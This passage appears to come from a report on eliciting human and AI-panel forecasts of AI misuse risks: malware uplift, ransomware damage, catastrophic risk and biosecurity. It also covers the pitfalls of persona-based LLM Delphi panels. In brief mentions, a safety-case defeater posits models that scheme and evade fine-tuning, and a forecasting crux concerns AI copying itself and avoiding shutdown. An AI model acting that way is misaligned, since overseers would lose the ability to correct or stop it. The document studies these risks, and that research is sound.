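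The experts met online for two hours in two separate groups, A and B. The organisers put people from the same organisation into different groups and gave both groups the same material. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. These are the means of the revised estimates:

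| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The gap averages 16.6 percentage points over the five puzzles. These means come from only a few people. Group A had four members and group B had three for the first two puzzles, and then one member of each had to leave. Murray and colleagues also excluded two experts who had misread the question.

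On the hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in group A, and 38% from both members of group B. The headline estimate for a model that has mastered Cybench is 40% to 65%, a range that contains none of these five answers. The summary warns that opinions diverged widely, but a reader would probably picture experts scattered across the range, not one group above it and the other below. A separate graph and the appendix, which lists every estimate, show this split.

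Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would supply much of what they are missing. Group B thought the puzzles are isolated and tidy, whereas building malware means handling many connected problems at once. It also thought few criminals know how to use a model well. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how often people succeed with and without AI.

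Discussion may have strengthened the split. One expert in group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle (possibly because of a misunderstanding) and changed to 30% after five minutes with two colleagues who had said about 25%. Another wrote, during the last puzzle, that the discussion had taught them to focus more on whether a puzzle resembled a real network than on whether it was hard. By the end, the experts within each group appeared to agree closely, so an organiser who had run only one group would have reported either 72% or 38%, with little sign of doubt. With so few people, though, the groups may simply have differed from the start.

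### Ten quantities for one kind of attack

Creating malware is one step in an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly damage from whole attacks in a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They modelled nine kinds of attack this way and asked human experts about one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part.

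The ransomware model has ten uncertain quantities, and each expert estimated all ten for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore gave 50 sets of answers per round, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a confidence that the true value lay between those two, and a reason. After the first round, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) led an online workshop on the points of disagreement. The experts then answered again on their own.

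Murray and colleagues combined the second-round answers by simulation:

1. Turn each expert's answers into a probability curve for each quantity.
2. Pick an expert at random, with equal chances for all nine.
3. Draw a value for every quantity from that expert's curves and calculate the damage.
4. Repeat many times and collect the results.

This is linear pooling with equal weights, applied to the final result rather than to each quantity separately. Drawing every quantity from the same expert matters because someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect their attempts to succeed more often. Averaging each quantity before multiplying would lose that connection, as in the two-safeguard example in the section on averaging.

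The simulation keeps the disagreement, but the main graph shows only the mean damage and the middle half of the simulated outcomes. For the human panel, the mean lies above the middle half, so at least three quarters of the outcomes were lower than the mean. That pattern could come from either two experts with very high estimates or nine experts who each allow for a small chance of enormous damage.

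The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's mean. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They treat a high correlation as a sign of appropriate self-doubt, assuming that all the experts have the same information. An expert with evidence that the others lack should be both far from the mean and confident, and would score badly on this measure.

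### Months of debate about catastrophe

None of these cyber experts spent more than a few hours in discussion together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried much longer exchanges in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and rewarded them for persuading each other. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate and millions of words, with the widest disagreement about AI.

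The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were domain experts who were concerned about the risk. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The table gives each group's median answers. "Catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

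| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

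The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three cited policymakers and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

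The eight weeks did clarify where the two groups disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of severe harm in the long run. They differed over how fast events would move and how far to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. A single pooled probability would omit this information, and its value would depend heavily on the formula. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

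### What has resolved since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when the institute first scored them. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

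This is not a strong reason to give the experts more weight on AI risk, because across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risks. Performance weighting therefore couldn't have settled the dispute. Combining forecasts did help with the short-term questions, where the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, though it did not clearly beat extending past trends.

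The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants in both groups thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, so the groups' agreement was not a sign of accuracy about the timing.

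A trial then tested the link between such abilities and real laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three tasks:

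| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show a benefit from AI. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. This gives some support to group B in the malware workshop, which doubted that solving puzzles carries over to real operations, although novices in a laboratory are very different from a criminal gang using newer models.

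The virologists were the least accurate group, even though they knew the most about the laboratory work. When Parry and colleagues ranked all participants by accuracy on 12 questions, the top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Performance weighting that excluded everyone below the top fifth would therefore have removed every virologist from the panel. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a single trial is weak evidence for excluding a profession.

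Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1% before the trial, a factor of 200, and the new estimates were noticeably less spread out. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from evidence and how much from conformity.

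### Fifty copies of one small model

Panels like these take skilled people weeks or months, so several researchers have tried replacing the people with AI models. Barrett and colleagues did this for the hypothetical cyber safety case described in the first section. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and instructed each to answer as a particular kind of expert, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. There were 40 roles, so ten of them occurred twice. The procedure adapts Delphi:

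1. Each copy gives a probability that an event will happen.
2. A program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers.
3. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the exercise ends. Otherwise each copy receives a summary of the answers and responds again, for up to five rounds.
4. The result is a weighted mean. A copy's weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds.

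The stopping rule can treat the panel as having reached consensus even when one estimate is far from the rest. If 49 copies produce estimates of 20% and one produces an estimate of 90%, the standard deviation is 9.8 points and the exercise ends.

The weights favour copies whose answers change little between rounds. Suppose one copy answers 20%, 21% and 20% in three rounds, while another answers 90%, then lowers this to 70% and 60% in response to the feedback. The first copy gets about 26 times the weight of the second. As written, the formula gives infinite weight to a copy that never changes its answer, and it can't assign any weights if the exercise ends after one round.

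Barrett and colleagues call the stable contributions more credible. Dalkey's experiments offer some support, because students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. But a student may keep an answer because of something they know, while a language model may repeat one only because the wording of its role makes it likely. Giving stable answers more weight would favor a copy that repeats a mistake five times over one that corrects it.

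Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which appeared after the model's training data ended. The AI panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and had a better calibration score, even though the humans could use more recent information.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a panel that answered 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The test also hinted at a link between disagreement and error. The copies' answers tended to vary more on questions the panel got wrong, though the result (p = 0.053) just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

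### What the plus-or-minus figures measure

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the safety case were to hold. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 67% that developers have reasons not to shut a system down and 69% that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. If the shutdown defeater fully undermined one part of the seven-part argument, confidence in that part would be 33% instead of the required 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these defeaters.

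Each estimate comes with a margin of between 4 and 7 points, for example 67% ± 6%. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times for each defeater, and the margin is the standard deviation of the ten final results. It measures how repeatable the procedure is, not the spread of opinion among 50 experts.

The difference is large because averaging 50 answers removes most of their variation. If the copies' answers varied independently with a standard deviation of 30 points, their simple average would have a standard deviation of only about 30/√50 = 4.2 points across runs. A margin of 4 points could therefore occur whether the copies nearly agreed or widely disagreed in every run.

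Repeatability also doesn't show that the answer is right. If GPT-4o-mini learned a mistaken picture of how companies behave under pressure, all 50 copies would start from that picture in all ten runs. The evaluators in the section on Dempster's rule had a similar problem because they had all heard the same developer briefing, but the copies share all their training. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human and AI panelists, which would at least bring in different sources of error.

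### Comparing AI panels with known results

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly and with stronger models. Its panels have five personas, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. In panels with multiple rounds, an AI mediator summarises the estimates and arguments without attributing them.

Lorenz and Fritz first had the panels predict benchmark results. For Cybench, which has published success rates for 20 AI agents, they hid one agent's rate, showed the panel the other 19 with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. They ran similar tests on two other cybersecurity benchmarks. For panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other agents' rates gave errors of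 12 to 20 points.

Memory doesn't explain the result, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to state Cybench rates without the surrounding data. The names of the agents were essential, however. Without names or a description of the benchmark, the correlation dropped to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. Guessing near the average would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high rate lowers the average of the rest.

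The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each panelist gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. If a safety case used such a range as the limits of what is plausible, the true rate would fall outside it far too often.

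Estimating a missing result from those of similar agents is also easier than judging a new danger. On CyberGym, the estimates were least accurate where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A panel judging whether a new model crosses a capability threshold will often be in that position. Lorenz and Fritz present benchmark accuracy as necessary for a reliable estimator, but not as proof that its estimates of unobservable risks are right.

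### AI panels beside human ones

They also gave the AI panels the questions from the malware workshop. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 agreed more closely with one human group than the other, but nobody knows which group was right. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still and differed from group A's by an average of 12.8 points.

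The AI panels and human groups differed most on a puzzle called Unbreakable. The AI panels put the attacker's chance of success at 51% to 61%, compared with 30% to 39% for the human groups. Some human experts had suspected that this puzzle took people a long time because it was tedious and not because it was hard. The AI panels may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

On the ransomware questions, the AI panels stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. The baseline was ten attackers. For the most capable hypothetical model, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Both AI panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, about equally often, even though their medians differed by a factor of more than six. Their reasons were therefore less useful for understanding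 the disagreement than published reasons usually are.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet study from the section on performance weighting with two AI panels. For 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels had medians of about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. For 2300, the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. This shows that an organiser can easily rerun an AI panel when evidence changes, but not that the new figures are better.

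Panels of AI models are attractive mainly because they cost little. Rerunning the ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 cost $10.94 and took less than 11 minutes. Murray and colleagues had already relied on this low cost in their own ransomware study, where human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, they used five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had one cybersecurity expert check the output for implausible values.

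On the ransomware scenario that both panels judged, Sonnet's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', and its estimates of total risk were also lower, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Its personas also disagreed less than the humans did. Narrow ranges can distort the result even when the best guesses are sound. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to small decreases in the best guesses and partly to the personas' ranges. Those ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, so they left out the rare, very costly outcomes that raise a mean. The second Livermore earthquake study had lowered its hazard estimates in much the same way.

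### Which differences survive feedback

Lorenz and Fritz measured how far apart the answers to the ransomware questions were before and after the panelists saw the mediator's summary:

| Difference per question | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Between models with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback reduced the difference between personas by about 80% but the difference between models by only 8%. The five personas in one panel ended within half a point of each other, while the same five personas on another model agreed just as closely on an answer more than four points away. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers might conclude that the question was settled.

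Each panel ran on a single model, so GPT-5.1 never received Opus 4.1's reasons. The gap between the models' estimates is therefore not evidence that the estimates would change little if the models saw each other's arguments. In the malware workshop, discussion likewise drew the members of each group together but left the groups apart.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore advise using the first-round spread and the differences between base models as signals of uncertainty, instead of the final spread. First-round answers come before any pressure to conform, and a second model has been trained differently and makes different mistakes. These signals are still incomplete, because models trained on much of the same text can share an error. Adding more personas to the same model does little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware exercise with five identical superforecasters,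 the panels' estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points.

AI models that act as judges raise the same problem. Murray and colleagues had an AI model rank one benchmark's tasks by difficulty in four ways, for example by scoring each task and by repeatedly picking the easiest one left. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which awards points for each position and adds them up. This evens out random errors, but if the model misunderstands a task, the mistake can appear in all four lists and remain in the merged ranking. They checked part of the ranking against a human expert's. Lorenz and Fritz used a single AI judge, GPT-5.5, to classify 1,862 written reasons from the human and AI panels, and note that a judge from the same family as one of the panels may be slightly biased.

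### A disagreement about the question

The AI panels seemed to disagree sharply with the human experts about how much ransom a successful attack brings in. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay in attacks without AI, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. Panelists then had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the amount paid when a victim pays and started from $550,000. Four of the five personas in each AI panel included the victims who pay nothing and started from about 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

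The AI panels' answer arguably fits the literal wording of the question better, but the study's designers had intended the other reading. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working text a model generates before its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons alone would not have revealed it, because they mentioned only modest increases and never the starting figure.

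Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. One persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. In the next round, that persona described itself as "an outlier on the high side" and cut its estimate to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona that had read the question as intended kept its answer and pointed out that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

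When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panels again, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel now closely matched the human medians at every level of AI ability. Estimates from Opus 4.1's panel still rose faster with ability than the human experts' did, with a first-round median of $1 million for the most capable AI, compared with $750,000 for the experts. Opus 4.1's panel and the experts therefore still disagreed about how much more money AI would help criminals extort, which is what the study set out to ask.
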